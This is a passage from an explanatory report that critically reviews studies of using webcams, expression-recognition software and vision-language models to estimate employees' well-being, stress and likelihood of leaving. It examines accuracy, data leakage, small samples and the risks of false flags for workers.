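If the same values came in reverse order, the slope would change to −0.06 and the other seven statistics would stay the same, so only the slope would show whether the person's mood rose or fell during the meeting. Calculating all eight statistics for each of the seven emotions produces 56 of the full set's 125 features.

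Other researchers have tried to keep more information about timing. Ilyas, Song and Gunes (2021), in *Inferring User Facial Affect in Work-like Settings*, filmed 12 people doing memory tests, a game of dexterity and video calls. They compared a model that used single frames with one that also used the rhythm of changes over a whole segment. During a stressful memory test, the segment model's output matched whether people said they felt negative, neutral or positive for about 8 of the 12, compared with 3 for the single-frame model. But when people recalled a sad memory on a call, the segment model's output matched for only 3 of the 12. With so few participants, these differences are only weak evidence that timing helps.

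Song and colleagues ran a larger test with 55 people at four sites, testing each model on a site they had left out of its training. Their best model for valence, which also used the rhythm of changes, had a balanced accuracy of 42.31%, compared with 33.33% for guessing among three classes. Taking the most common frame label did worse than this model. Better use of timing can improve a score, but the best model was still only about nine percentage points more accurate than guessing.

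### Training on survey answers

The 125 features can be used to estimate well-being only after a model has linked them to questionnaire answers. Müller and colleagues averaged each student's answers for each part of PERMA and trained a separate model for each of the five parts. They used 80% of the 104 records, or about 83, for training and kept the rest for testing. The features therefore outnumber the training records, and with so many, some will match the answers by chance.

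To reduce this risk, the researchers selected a smaller set of features. They rated the candidates with seven statistical filters, gave each filter equal weight, and kept the set with the highest total. They used only the training records, which prevented information from the test records from influencing the choice. Such leakage makes a model look more accurate than it is. Another form of leakage is harder to rule out, because a student could contribute up to three records and the paper describes no rule for keeping them all in either the training set or the test set. If a student appears in both, a model can do well partly by learning that student's personal habits.

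The researchers trained some models to predict the score itself and others to predict whether it was high or low relative to the group's median. If the median for positive emotion is 8 out of 10, a student who answers 7 may count as low even though she is fairly happy.

A single answer also has to describe a long stretch of video. Slapničar, Anžur and colleagues, in *Contact-Free Emotion Recognition for Monitoring of Well-Being*, ran into this problem with recordings that each had one emotion label. They used Google's MediaPipe software to measure 52 facial movements ten times a second. In many frames from recordings labelled "happiness", the measure of smiling was close to zero. A model trained on such frames learns to classify unsmiling faces as happy, which is sometimes correct but makes the pattern harder to learn.

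Slapničar and colleagues also found large differences between people. A general model was right only about 30% of the time for people it had not been trained on. Models trained for each person averaged 73% accuracy, ranging from about 40% to over 90%. Accuracy would probably be lower in an office, because the researchers trained and tested each model on different parts of the same recordings. A personal model would also require each employee to supply labelled examples of her own emotions, which would take much of the effort that video was supposed to save.

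### Which features drove the prediction?

Müller and colleagues used SHAP values to see which features mattered. SHAP values use a method from game theory to divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. Suppose a model predicts employees' scores for relationships from two features, gaze and video brightness. Its average prediction is 5.0, and its prediction for Ana is 7.0. It would predict 6.0 from her gaze alone and 5.5 from the brightness of her video alone. Gaze adds 1.0 to the prediction if it is considered first and 1.5 if it is considered after brightness, so its SHAP value is the average, 1.25. Brightness accounts for the remaining 0.75.

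Gaze adds 1.0 when it comes first (from 5.0 to 6.0) and 1.5 when it comes second (from 5.5 to 7.0), so its SHAP value is the average, 1.25. Brightness adds 0.5 when it comes first and 1.0 when it comes second, so its value is 0.75. The two values add up to the full 2.0 points. With more features, the method averages over all possible orders.

SHAP values show how much each input raised or lowered a model's prediction, whether or not the model is accurate. They don't show that Ana would have better relationships if she looked at people more. In the student data, darker images strongly raised the predicted relationships score, yet Müller and colleagues suggest in their discussion that "more light" may be what matters, which is the opposite of that result. Lighting may not have been the cause in either direction, since the teams at the darker tables may simply have got on better. The researchers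 say that their results show links, not causes.

### What vision-language models change

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. A developer can show it a face and ask which emotion the person appears to express, instead of training an emotion classifier. According to the review *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), such models aren't limited to a fixed list of labels and can give reasons for their answers. Some can also replace several programs. FaceLLM, for example, estimates both expression and head pose.

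General-purpose models did not do very well at first. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested 20 of them on 11,072 faces. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the right label 61.55% of the time, while a small model the team trained specifically for faces reached 68.84%. GPT-5 scored 23.23%, largely because it tended to answer "neutral" when an image was blurry. That would be a serious fault in an office, where an employee's apparent mood would depend on how far she sat from the camera. Newer general-purpose models have replaced those tested, so these scores are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026.

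More recent work suggests that some of the remaining apparent errors come from the labels. *When Models Disagree with the Majority* (Pandey, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2026) used 11,697 short videos, each labelled by ten people. The open model Qwen3-VL matched the majority label 58.13% of the time without special training and 75.40% with it. The trained model's balanced accuracy was 82% when all ten people agreed but 52% when only six did. Among the untrained model's errors on disputed videos, 62% matched at least one person's label, compared with the 43% expected from the model's usual confusions alone. Pandey and colleagues therefore recommend keeping every person's label, not only the majority label. *Chehre* (2026) applies a similar idea to 2,111 expression videos, comparing the spread of a model's answers with the spread of human ratings.

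The wording of the prompt is a new source of error. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a test in which four psychology experts had rated 2,500 computer-generated portraits for 40 emotions. One prompt told models to name exactly 25 emotions per face, so a model that detected three had to make up 22. On the five emotions that experts agreed on most, Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement score with the experts was about 0 with this prompt and 0.43 with another, compared with 0.47 between two experts.

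Hallmen and colleagues then asked eleven open models a separate yes-or-no question about each emotion and used the probability of "yes" instead of the written answer. Average agreement with an expert rose from 0.43 to 0.55, which was higher than the agreement between two experts. The models became better at judging how a face looks to others, but the improvement may not carry over to offices, since it was small and varied between models on photographs of real people posing expressions. The result also means that a vendor could change every employee's score by rewriting a prompt.

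Vision-language models mainly replace the middle steps of the process. An employer who wants individual scores still has to work out which face belongs to whom, combine thousands of judgements and link the result to well-being. Pandey and colleagues gave their models sixteen frames from each short clip. Sixteen frames spread over a ninety-minute meeting would be one every five or six minutes, so a developer would have to cut the meeting into clips and choose how to combine the answers. The model can describe each clip fluently, but turning those descriptions into a PERMA score would still require employees to fill in questionnaires.

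## How well do the scores match what employees report in surveys?

In most studies that have compared them, the scores match employees' survey answers poorly. Models trained on the student teams' videos predicted whether a student's well-being was high or low only slightly better than guessing. When technology workers kept diaries while being monitored by webcam, the software's scores matched the diaries about a third of the time, roughly what chance would produce. Some results are better, but they often depend on data other than video.

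### The student teams

Müller and colleagues used two methods to compare their models' predictions with the 104 sets of survey answers from the 56 students who had consented.

The regression models predicted each student's score for each part of PERMA. On average, their error was 1.5% smaller than the error from predicting the group's average for everybody. If predicting the average missed by 10 points on a 100-point scale, the models would miss by 9.85. The comparison put the models at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers calculated the average from the test records, which nobody could do in advance. Even so, an improvement this small would be of no practical use to an employer.

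The classification models sorted students into high and low scorers. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, and the models beat this by an average of 5.6% according to the paper's results section, or 5.1% according to its discussion. The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points. Using the 5.6% figure, the average balanced accuracy was about 55.6% if the gain is in percentage points, or about 52.8% if it is relative to the baseline.

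The lower figure is a real possibility. *Predicting Individual Well-Being in Teamwork Contexts Based on Speech Features* (Zeulner, Hagerer and colleagues, 2024) analysed sound from the same workshop, and the two papers share several authors. The 2024 paper describes an average balanced accuracy of 62.7% as an improvement of 25.4%, which is relative to the baseline.

Both kinds of model beat the baseline for all five parts of PERMA except meaning. Müller and colleagues conclude that a sense of meaning is hard to detect from video alone. This is plausible, because a student can enjoy her teammates' company while thinking the project is pointless.

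No single feature had a correlation above about 0.3 with any part of PERMA, so none accounted for more than about 9% of the variation in scores. Answers to well-being questionnaires are fairly stable over short periods, so an employee's last survey answer would probably predict her next one much better than any single video feature.

### Could the gain be luck?

Even the correlation of 0.3 may be a coincidence. With 104 records, two unrelated measurements will often have a correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative. The researchers had 125 features and five scores, which makes 625 pairs. If none of the features had anything to do with well-being, and the pairs were independent, we would still expect the largest correlation to be about 0.3. Many of the features overlap, which lowers this figure somewhat, but the largest correlation in the study is close to what chance would produce.

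The test set was also very small, at about 21 records (a fifth of 104), so each classification model had to sort roughly ten high scorers from eleven low scorers. If researchers repeated the test on different people, the balanced accuracy of a model that guesses would typically vary by about 11 percentage points (the standard error, 0.5/√21). Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 21 records would get at least 12 right (57%) about a third of the time.

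The average over the five parts of PERMA varies less by chance than any one result. If the five results were independent, its standard error would be 11/√5, or about 5 points. But they come from the same students and videos, so the true figure is between 5 and 11. A gain of 5.6 points is therefore little more than one standard error at best. For a gain of that size in one part of PERMA to be twice its standard error, the study would have needed about 320 test records, or about 1,600 records in total with the same 80/20 split.

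The possible leakage mentioned earlier could also have inflated the result. The 104 records came from 56 students, so a random split would almost certainly put some students in both the training and test sets. Zeulner and colleagues' speech study treated each day as independent and used up to three records per speaker. If the video models learned which students tend to give high answers, they would do even worse with people they had never seen.

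Müller and colleagues also dropped records in which a student had the same score for every part of PERMA, and Zeulner and colleagues dropped three people who had given the top score to all 16 questions. Researchers commonly do this to exclude people who click through a survey without thinking about their answers, but a company's staff will include such people, and the software would have to score them too.

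### Students in a workshop, not employees at work

Zeulner and colleagues describe the course as one for early- and mid-career professionals. Of the 20 people who filled in a personal questionnaire, 11 were engineers and 10 were aged 31 to 35, which makes them more like office workers than a group of 19-year-old students would be. But the teams formed around projects that the students preferred, and taking part in the research had no effect on their grades. An employee whose manager can see her score has more reason to control both her face and her survey answers than these students had.

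Most of the students also seem to have been fairly content. On a scale of 1 to 7, scores for two parts of PERMA ranged from 3 to 7, and the ranges for the other three were narrower. The models therefore had few very unhappy people to train on. This may have made prediction harder than it would be in a company where some staff are thriving and others are close to quitting. It also means the study did not test whether a camera can find the employees who most need help.

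Another problem is that the video and the survey covered different things. Zeulner and colleagues report that teamwork took up only about a quarter of the daily schedule and workshops filled the rest, but they assumed that the daily survey reflected only the teamwork. If a student had a cheerful hour with her team after a frustrating morning and gave the day a low score, the software would be counted as wrong even if it had read her face correctly.

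### Unstable explanations

Different models of the same score mostly relied on different behaviour, although we might expect them to rely on similar behaviour if they had captured a strong pattern. For positive emotion, the classification model relied on signs of surprise and the absence of strongly neutral expressions, while the regression model relied on how often a student looked at others. For engagement, the classification model relied on head movement and mutual looking, while the regression model relied on expressions.

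The paper contradicts itself about head movement, as it does about brightness. In the regression results, a higher minimum head speed raised the relationships score, but in the discussion, Müller and colleagues write that calmer head movements seem to improve relationships.

Their conclusion about meaning has the least support. They write that a sense of meaning seems "strongly tied to an increasing feeling of control", because the models predicted a higher score for meaning when estimated dominance was rising. But those models did no better than the baseline, so the features they used to make predictions are not evidence about what makes work meaningful.

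Müller and colleagues acknowledge that they had few records and that their results apply only to this case. They present their findings partly as hypotheses for psychologists to test. The study is a reasonable source of such hypotheses, but it is not evidence that a product based on the same method works.

### Technology workers and their diaries

Kaur, McDuff and colleagues (2022), in *I Didn't Know I Looked Angry*, tested expression software on people doing their normal jobs. They recruited 15 people at a large technology company, mostly in research roles, and put a webcam on top of each person's monitor for one day. About every half hour, the participants wrote in a diary what they were doing and how they felt. The researchers checked that nobody sat in poor light or in front of a bright window, which favoured the software.

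The software gave probabilities for eight expressions, and its reported accuracy at labelling expressions was about 87%. To compare its results with the diaries, the researchers sorted both into positive, neutral and negative. They matched each diary entry with the software's average over the five minutes before it. Gaps in the diaries and time away from the desk reduced the number of pairs to 215.

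"Neutral" was the most common label for all 15 people, and for 11 of them it was the strongest label in every interval of the day. The researchers therefore ignored it and used the strongest remaining emotion. The resulting labels matched the diary 35.4% of the time. The diary entries were spread fairly evenly over the three categories, so labels unrelated to people's feelings would have matched about a third of them.

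The researchers then tried to improve the match by looking for "spikes", moments when an emotion was stronger than usual for that person, and ignoring emotions that the software detected nearly all day. This raised agreement only to 36.3%. Next, they added data on computer use. If someone was typing or clicking more than usual and leaning towards the screen, the researchers changed a negative or neutral reading to positive, because participants had explained that they often looked grim when absorbed in their work. Agreement rose to 58.6%.

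That figure is probably too optimistic, because the researchers took the rule from interviews with these 15 people and then tested it on the same people. The rule also didn't help in every case. When they applied it to the strongest emotion instead of to spikes, agreement fell to 30.2%. Much of the improvement came from keyboard, mouse and posture data, so it isn't evidence that the software had become better at reading faces.

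After the changes, the software and the diaries no longer differed significantly in their overall shares of positive, neutral and negative readings. But about 89 of the 215 individual readings were still wrong. Only 15 of these confused positive with negative, and the rest confused one of the two with neutral. Software could therefore be roughly right about a whole department while being wrong about many of the people in it.

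Some of the mistakes had simple causes. One participant, who was short and sat far from the screen, looked up at it, and the software often labelled this as anger. It labelled another participant's yawns as surprise. Kaur and colleagues counted surprise as a positive emotion, so the software could score a tired employee as feeling positive.

The diaries had errors too. The software registered spikes of surprise when one participant read an exciting research paper, but the participant forgot to mention it in the diary. Kaur and colleagues argue that self-reports are therefore not the ground truth either, and that neither measure should replace the other. Forgotten moments can explain some of the disagreement, but are unlikely to explain most of it, because participants described their feelings every half hour and had little time to forget.

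In interviews the next day, participants looked at charts of the software's output with their own diary entries marked on them, and judged 183 of the 215 readings (85%) to be accurate. They were judging the activity data as well as the emotion labels, and Kaur and colleagues warn that low expectations may have made them generous. People also readily find reasons why a chart about themselves might be right. A vendor could truthfully report that users judged 85% of readings accurate, even if the emotion labels matched those users' diary entries only about as often as expected by chance.

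### Simulated offices

In the study by Song and colleagues, 55 volunteers in three countries did tasks that resemble work. They did memory tests, talked on video calls and picked up small objects with tweezers, as on an assembly line. After most tasks, they rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were on scales of 1 to 9. The best model for pleasantness had a balanced accuracy of 42.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The best model for intensity reached 41.2%.

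This is better evidence of a real signal than the student-team result, because the researchers tested each model on people from a site not used to train it. But the paper reports 42.3% as the best pleasantness model's average across the four sites, while its separate results for those sites range from 33.2% to 37.2% and average 34.5%, barely above guessing. Song and colleagues do not explain the difference.

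The model was least accurate when people's feelings changed most. Participants rated their feelings 5.8 on average when they looked silently at a video-call screen, 7.1 after describing their happiest memory and 4.0 after describing a very sad one. The model's balanced accuracy was 53% for the silent call, 33% for the happy memory and 29% for the sad one. Talking may have been part of the problem, since it moves the mouth in ways that have little to do with mood. If so, the software would be less reliable in meetings, one of the main places employers might want to use it.

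The smaller study by Ilyas and colleagues used similar tasks, but the results followed a different pattern. The best model's scores matched the reports of only about 2 of 12 people during the silent call, and 9 of 12 during an easy round of the tweezers game. The two studies may share some participants, because both used 12 people in Cambridge. Because the same task was one of the easiest in one study and the hardest in the other, an employer can't assume that the accuracy from a vendor's test will hold in her own office.

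### Remote workers over a month

One day is too short to learn how a person usually looks. Morshed, Hernandez and colleagues followed 46 remote employees of a large technology company for four weeks in *Advancing the Understanding and Measurement of Workplace Stress in Remote Information Workers*. Participants received a prompt about every hour asking how stressed they had been in the past 30 minutes. They submitted 4,747 reports. The average of about 103 per person was nearly as many as the student-team study had in total.

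Software on each participant's computer measured 12 facial movements once a second, estimated heart rate from small changes in the colour of the face, and logged emails, calendar appointments, typing and application use. The models could also use participants' answers about sleep, meals and coffee. Morshed and colleagues conclude that such data can detect stress effectively, but that earlier data from the same worker is critical. Because the models could use so many sources, a good result doesn't show that the webcam was responsible for it.

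The researchers split each person's reports into high and low stress relative to that person's own answers. This makes sense for noticing when someone is having a worse day than usual, but not for comparing employees, because even someone who is always exhausted has a "low" half. The researchers also excluded three people whose answers hardly varied, although a real system would have to deal with such people.

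In the survey data, self-reported stress had a correlation of −0.33 with how pleasant people felt and 0.55 with how demanding their work was. Even software that measured pleasant feeling perfectly would therefore account for only about 11% of the variation in stress. People can enjoy a stressful day or be bored and unhappy on a calm one. An employer looking for stressed employees would probably learn more by asking about their workload than by measuring their smiles.

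### What the wider literature adds

The review by Anžur and colleagues suggests that little research fits the question. Their searches found 644 studies, and they kept 35 after adding some by hand. Few of the 35 took place in workplaces, and the reviewers describe most of them as proofs of concept. Eight concerned lack of sleep, mainly in drivers, and only seven concerned engagement. The reviewers did not follow the usual guidelines for systematic reviews, so they may have missed relevant studies.

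Some of the accuracy figures in the review are far higher than those above. One system sorted students' engagement into four levels with 71% accuracy, using expressions, gestures and posture. Another estimated engagement in online meetings with 96% accuracy, using facial video and physiological signals. But engagement in these studies mostly meant visible behaviour, such as whether someone seemed to be paying attention. Anžur and colleagues note that this differs from their own definition, which includes energy, dedication and absorption in one's work. These qualities are much harder to detect on camera than whether an employee is facing the screen.

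### Speech, wearables and computer logs

Speech predicted well-being better than video did in the student workshop. Zeulner and colleagues measured how long people spoke, how often they interrupted and how their voices varied. Balanced accuracy was 78% for positive emotion, 74% for relationships and 61% for meaning, but only 50% for engagement and accomplishment. The most useful feature was variation in how excited a voice sounded, and more variation went with higher well-being.

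Like the video results, these results come from a small test set. The researchers had 87 records before removing outliers, which left about 17 for the test, so the standard error for each part was about 12 points. The 78% is probably more than luck, but the true figure could be much lower. Zeulner and colleagues write in the abstract that the method could "automatically predict individual well-being in teams", but they say in their limitations section that it did not perform well enough to do so reliably.

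Wearables and other sensors measure the body more directly. Anžur and colleagues describe a study that used a smartwatch and a phone to distinguish high from low stress with about 60% accuracy. In another, a radar sensor measured heartbeat, breathing and fidgeting, and sorted people into three levels of stress with a median accuracy of over 84%. The radar figure is much higher than any from the expression studies, although the review does not specify whether the stress levels came from people's own reports. Stress affects heartbeat and breathing, but so do coffee and climbing stairs. Wearables also work only if people remember to charge them and put them on.

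Computer logs are the cheapest alternative, and the study by Yu and colleagues tested them more carefully than most. For each of the 17 participants, the researchers trained the model on earlier days and tested it on later ones, leaving out a whole day in between. Taking square roots of the errors to convert them back to points on the 0 to 6 scale gives a typical miss of about 0.88 points for the model and 0.92 for a prediction based on each person's past average. A month of logging someone's computer use therefore improved the prediction by about 0.04 points.

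That study also recorded participants with a camera and an eye tracker, but the published test used only computer activity. Testing the video the same way would be informative. The student-team study compared its models with guessing and with the group's average, but not with each student's own average. A model can beat the group's average just by learning who is usually cheerful, and an employer could learn that from one survey.

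### What this accuracy would mean for one employee

Suppose a company has 200 employees and 20 of them are burnt out. Its software identifies 55.6% of the burnt-out employees (its sensitivity) and clears 55.6% of the others (its specificity). This is only an illustration, because Müller and colleagues did not measure burnout. The 55.6% figure is the more generous reading of their average result.

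In a company of 200 people where 20 are burnt out, the software would flag about 11 of those 20 and about 80 of the other 180. Only about 12% of the 91 people flagged would be burnt out, compared with 10% of the whole company. Choosing 91 people at random would find about 9 of the 20, about 2 fewer than the software.

The table gives the same calculation for other levels of accuracy. The second and third rows use the average results for video and speech, and the fourth uses the best result for speech. The last row is hypothetical.

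| Sensitivity and specificity | Correctly flagged (of 20) | Wrongly flagged (of 180) | Share of flagged employees who are burnt out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 55.6% | 11 | 80 | 12% |
| 62.7% | 13 | 67 | 16% |
| 78% | 16 | 40 | 28% |
| 90% | 18 | 18 | 50% |

Even at 90%, half of the flagged employees would not be burnt out. How much harm this causes depends on how the flags are used. If the software privately suggests that someone take a break, a false alarm is a small nuisance. If the list goes to a manager deciding on promotions, she may pass over dozens of healthy people and assume that the nine burnt-out employees not on the list can take on more work.

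Measuring people every day reduces random errors, which tend to cancel out, but many of the errors are not random. The software would probably misread the participant with upturned eyes as angry every day, and more data would only make the employer more confident in the mistake. Averaging over a team reduces errors that vary between people, but if a dim room makes everyone look sad, the whole team's score will still fall.

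### The researchers' case for cameras

Researchers who develop these systems reasonably complain that surveys are slow or, if frequent, a burden. According to Sun, whose study filmed one office for thirty months, surveys offer weekly detail at best, and studies with repeated prompts rarely last more than four weeks. A camera can record for much longer without any effort from employees.

The other attraction is speed. Zeulner and colleagues want to give people quick feedback, which they call "virtual mirroring", on how they communicate. Someone who learns straight after a meeting that she kept interrupting her colleagues can behave differently in the next one. Morshed and colleagues hope that software that recognises stress as it happens could help people manage it before it does harm.

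This is a good argument for feedback on behaviour, which software can measure fairly directly. An employee can check whether she interrupted people and act on that without a well-being score. The argument is weaker for feedback on feelings, because there is no value in telling an employee within seconds that she is unhappy if the software is right only slightly more often than a coin toss.

Using cameras instead of surveys would also save only a modest amount of time. The survey in the student workshop had 16 questions and took three to five minutes. If 200 employees answered it every week, it would take 10 to 17 hours of working time in total, but only a few minutes per person. Cameras would not save all of that time, because Morshed and colleagues found that the models need earlier data from the same worker.

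A more realistic aim is to survey employees less often, perhaps once a month, and use the software to look for changes between surveys. The software would have to detect when a person's well-being rises or falls from their own usual level. The student-team study did not test that, because it classified people as high or low relative to the group.

Several of the technology workers liked the idea of using the software as a private journal of their working day. One wanted to correct its labels so that it stopped recording yawns as surprise. Kaur and colleagues suggest building on this by combining automatic readings with occasional questions to the user. Corrections like these could make the software more accurate for the person who supplies them, but only if that person is honest. Another participant would not even install it without a guarantee that nobody else could see the data.

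## What did thirty months of filming one office show?

The longest study of employees' faces at work produced WELD, a dataset that Sun built from video of one Chinese software company between November 2021 and May 2024. It contains 733,780 expression readings from 49 people. The data show how expression software behaves over a long period, but very little about how the employees felt, because nobody asked them. Several striking results from the first version of the paper shrank or disappeared when Sun analysed the data more carefully.

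### Four cameras and sixty desks

The project reused the company's security cameras. Four on the ceiling covered an open-plan office with about 60 desks. Software found the faces, identified the employees and assigned each face the usual seven emotion probabilities. It analysed a person's face at most once every ten seconds, or 360 times an hour, but the average during working hours was 14. Sun attributes the difference to time away from desks, though people looking down or facing away from the camera probably account for some of it.

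Faces in the footage must often have been small. The cameras had a 95-degree field of view and recorded in 1080p, which is normally 1,920 pixels wide, so a face five metres away would be about 26 pixels across. That is roughly half the width of the tiny images in the FER2013 dataset.

Some employees also appear far more often than others. Three people supplied 52.2% of the readings, and one of them supplied about a quarter, so an average over all the readings mostly describes these three. The median employee had 1,649 readings, and at least one had a single reading. Only 22 people were on camera on at least 60 days, and Sun used this group for most of the analyses.

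The software agreed 88.2% of the time with the two coders who labelled 1,000 frames by hand, which is surprisingly high for ceiling cameras. In *AffectNet* (2017), which introduced a large set of face images from the web, two annotators chose the same label for only 60.7% of images, although they had more categories. If the 88.2% is right, the software was good at judging how these employees looked to other people.

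The employees answered no surveys, so nothing in the data links the readings to their feelings. Average valence, the score from unpleasant to pleasant, was below zero on weekdays and at weekends. It was also slightly below zero in a recurring pattern that Sun labels "Joyful". It is far more likely that zero on this scale doesn't mean a neutral mood than that the staff were mildly unhappy for two and a half years.

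### Two versions of the same study

Sun published the first version in October 2025 and a heavily revised one in 2026. In the revision's acknowledgements, Sun credits Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, with helping to find statistical inconsistencies in earlier versions.

| | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 49 |
| Readings | 733,651 | 733,780 |
| Weekend improvement in valence | 192% | 43.1% |
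| AUC for predicting who would leave | 1.0 | 0.79 |
| Access to the data | Public, with restrictions on use | Small public sample; researchers apply for the rest |

The first version also reported 91.2% accuracy at classifying emotions, but without the employees' own answers, the models could at best have learned to reproduce labels from the software or the coders.

### Can software tell who will leave?

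An AUC of 1.0 means the model ranked every employee who left above every employee who stayed. If that result held up, employers would have a strong reason to buy such a system, since replacing staff is expensive. They could also use it to deny training or promotion to people who had no plans to leave.

In the revision, Sun warns against believing any figure close to 1.0. A pilot test had produced an AUC of 0.99 because its features came from each person's whole time on camera, including the days just before departure. This is called leakage, because the model was tested with information it would not have in real use. An employer predicting in March whether someone will leave in June would not yet have video from April and May.

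Leakage can occur even if people's faces reveal nothing about their plans. The company changed its software in the summer of 2023, which shifted the readings. If the new version gave lower anger probabilities, anyone who stayed until 2024 would have some of these lower readings, while anyone who left in 2022 would have none. A model could then use average anger to identify who was still there and would appear to have predicted who would leave.

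For the revised test, Sun used only the first 30 days on which each person appeared. The features included the average of each emotion and how much it varied from day to day. The test covered the 27 people with at least 30 such days, and Sun counted 14 of them as having left. Sun trained each model on 26 people and tested it on the remaining one.

The best model by this measure had an AUC of 0.79, but it classified only 18 of the 27 people correctly. Predicting that everyone would leave would have been correct for 14 of them. With so few people, the AUC has a standard error of about 0.09 by a standard formula, so the true value could easily be below 0.7.

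It was also uncertain who had left. Sun inferred that people had left if they had been absent from the footage for more than 90 days when the study ended, so someone on long leave or working from home would count as having left.

### Why the concordance index was so much lower

AUC treats leaving as a yes-or-no outcome and ignores when it happens. This is a problem when people join at different times, because a recent recruit has had little time to leave. The concordance index measures how well a model ranks people by how soon they leave. *Review and evaluation of performance measures for survival prediction models* explains that it uses only pairs of people in which the shorter time ended in a departure. The index is the share of those pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the person who left sooner.

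Suppose Ana leaves after 100 days and Ben after 400. Chloe has worked for 200 days when the study ends and is still employed.

| Pair | Who left sooner? |
|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | Ana |
| Ana and Chloe | Ana, because Chloe was still there after 100 days |
| Ben and Chloe | Unknown, because Chloe may stay for more than 400 days |

A model estimates the risk of leaving at 70% for Ben, 60% for Ana and 20% for Chloe. Its AUC is a perfect 1.0, because Ben and Ana, who both left, have higher risks than Chloe. But its concordance index is only 0.5, because it ranks Ana and Chloe correctly and Ana and Ben incorrectly, and the third pair isn't counted.

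Sun's model scored 0.52 on a scale where, as with AUC, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* notes that this measure and AUC are equivalent for yes-or-no outcomes. The same guide says that 0.6 might count as high in fields where prediction is difficult.

Sun attributes the gap to length of employment. In this explanation, short-term employees were more common among those who left and had different early readings, so the model learned to recognise short employment rather than an approaching departure.

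One problem with that explanation is that a model that could recognise who would stay only briefly should do well on the concordance index, which measures that ability. Sun's counts don't fit the explanation well either. Among the 22 people with at least 60 days on camera, 14 had left. The number was still 14 among the 27 with at least 30 days, so all five people with 30 to 59 days counted as still employed.

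Hiring date may be a better explanation. If those five people joined shortly before the study ended, they had little time to leave. Their first 30 days would also have come after the software change, so a model could identify them from the new software's readings and correctly predict that they had not left. This would raise the AUC even if the readings contained no information about their feelings. The published results don't show whether this happened, partly because Sun used a different kind of model for the concordance index.

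The sample of 27 people is too small for an index of 0.52 to rule out a weak signal. But none of the eight features in Sun's published comparison was significantly related to how soon people left. Sun concludes that early facial readings alone should not be used to predict departures.

In the 30 days before people left their jobs, the odds that Sun classified a day as "joyful" were about twice as high as usual. Sun suggests that people who have decided to leave may feel relieved. The evidence is weak, because it comes from 14 departures at most and one person's days resemble each other. If the pattern is real, a manager who used the software to look for gloomy faces might pick the wrong people as being at risk of leaving.

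### Weekends and tomorrow's mood

The weekend result shows how a percentage can exaggerate a small difference. In the revision, average valence was −0.1446 on weekdays and −0.0823 at weekends. The difference of 0.0623 is 43.1% of the weekday figure but only about 3% of the scale from −1 to +1. Percentages are a poor way to describe changes on such a scale because the same change becomes a larger percentage as the starting value approaches zero. If the weekday average had been about −0.032, the same difference would have been an improvement of about 192%, which is the figure given in the first version.

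Sun compares the result with surveys that find people happier at weekends. But the weekend readings came only from people in the office, so they could not measure the pleasure of a day off. These people may have been more relaxed because the office was quiet, or they may have been different people from those there during the week. Sun's narrow margin of error (0.0610 to 0.0636) doesn't account for this. Sun calculated it as if each reading were separate evidence, even though three people supplied more than half of them.

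Valence also followed a daily pattern, peaking at noon and falling to its lowest point at 1 p.m. The dip after lunch appeared in 19 of the 22 regular employees, which makes this pattern more convincing than the weekend difference. Its cause is unclear. People may be happier at lunch, or talking and eating may change how the software labels their faces.

An employer would probably care more about forecasts than about such averages. Sun tested whether software could predict the group's average valence one day ahead. Sun trained the models on earlier data and used them to forecast the last 90 days. The simplest method was to assume that tomorrow would be the same as today.

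| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Repeat the previous day's value | 0.039 |
| Repeat the value from a week earlier | 0.062 |
| Small recurrent neural network | 0.077 |
| Statistical model with a weekly cycle | 0.088 |
| Neural network using the past 14 days | 1.27 |

Repeating the previous day's value predicted mood more accurately than any of the models. But it accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the test period and can never predict a change in mood, so it isn't a useful early warning. The last network's typical error was more than half the length of the scale, so it must have failed badly rather than merely lacked useful information.

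Sun also tested whether moods passed from one employee to another. The first method checked whether one person's valence helped to predict another's a day or more later, and found 8 links among 296 possible ones. A second method, which can also detect less regular relationships, found 24 links, none of which were among the first 8.

Sun suggests that the methods detect different mechanisms. Chance is a simpler explanation for many of the links, at least for the second method, which counted any link above the 95th percentile of random results. We would expect about 15 of the 296 to pass that threshold even if no moods spread. A manager who used such a chart to find who was "spreading" a bad mood could easily blame someone because of a chance result.

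### A software upgrade and a lockdown

Sun searched the 30 months for an abrupt change in the group's valence and found one on 2 June 2023. Sun attributed the change to the software upgrade rather than to anything that happened to the staff. The dates don't quite match, since the gap in the data during the upgrade ran from 8 July to 23 August. The method may have placed the break too early, or something else may have changed in June. Without survey answers from that summer, there is no good way to tell.

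The upgrade accounted for 7.6% of the variation in employees' daily valence, more than twice as much as the day of the week (3.3%). Stable differences between people accounted for 19.3% and the month for 29.8%. These shares depend on the order in which Sun added the factors, because each share includes only variation that earlier factors didn't account for. Sun added the upgrade last, so the month's share may include some of the upgrade's effect. It could also reflect seasonal daylight, since the office had no special lighting for the cameras.

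None of these four factors accounted for the remaining 40.1% of the variation. Sun calls it irreducible noise, which is too strong because the analysis left out workload, deadlines, illness and arguments, all of which could affect someone's expression from one day to the next.

In a simple before-and-after comparison, valence was 0.4 standard deviations lower during the Shanghai lockdown of spring 2022, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This result calls for similar caution, because it is plausible enough that a company could easily have put it in a report on staff morale.

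Sun then ran three stricter tests. In the first, Sun adjusted for the existing trend and the day of the week, and found no significant drop when the lockdown began. In the second, Sun repeated the analysis with 1,000 fake lockdown dates from the preceding months, and 94% of them produced a larger shift than the real date. In the third, Sun used earlier data to forecast what the readings would have been without a lockdown, and the actual readings differed from the forecast by an average of only 0.021. Sun says the actual readings were slightly higher than the forecast, but the paper's formula implies they were slightly lower.

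The most likely explanation is that valence had already been falling for about two months. This doesn't show that the lockdown left employees' well-being unharmed. If the office was in Shanghai, many of them would have been at home, out of the cameras' view, and if it was elsewhere, the lockdown would have affected them less directly.

### Why did so many faces seem angry?

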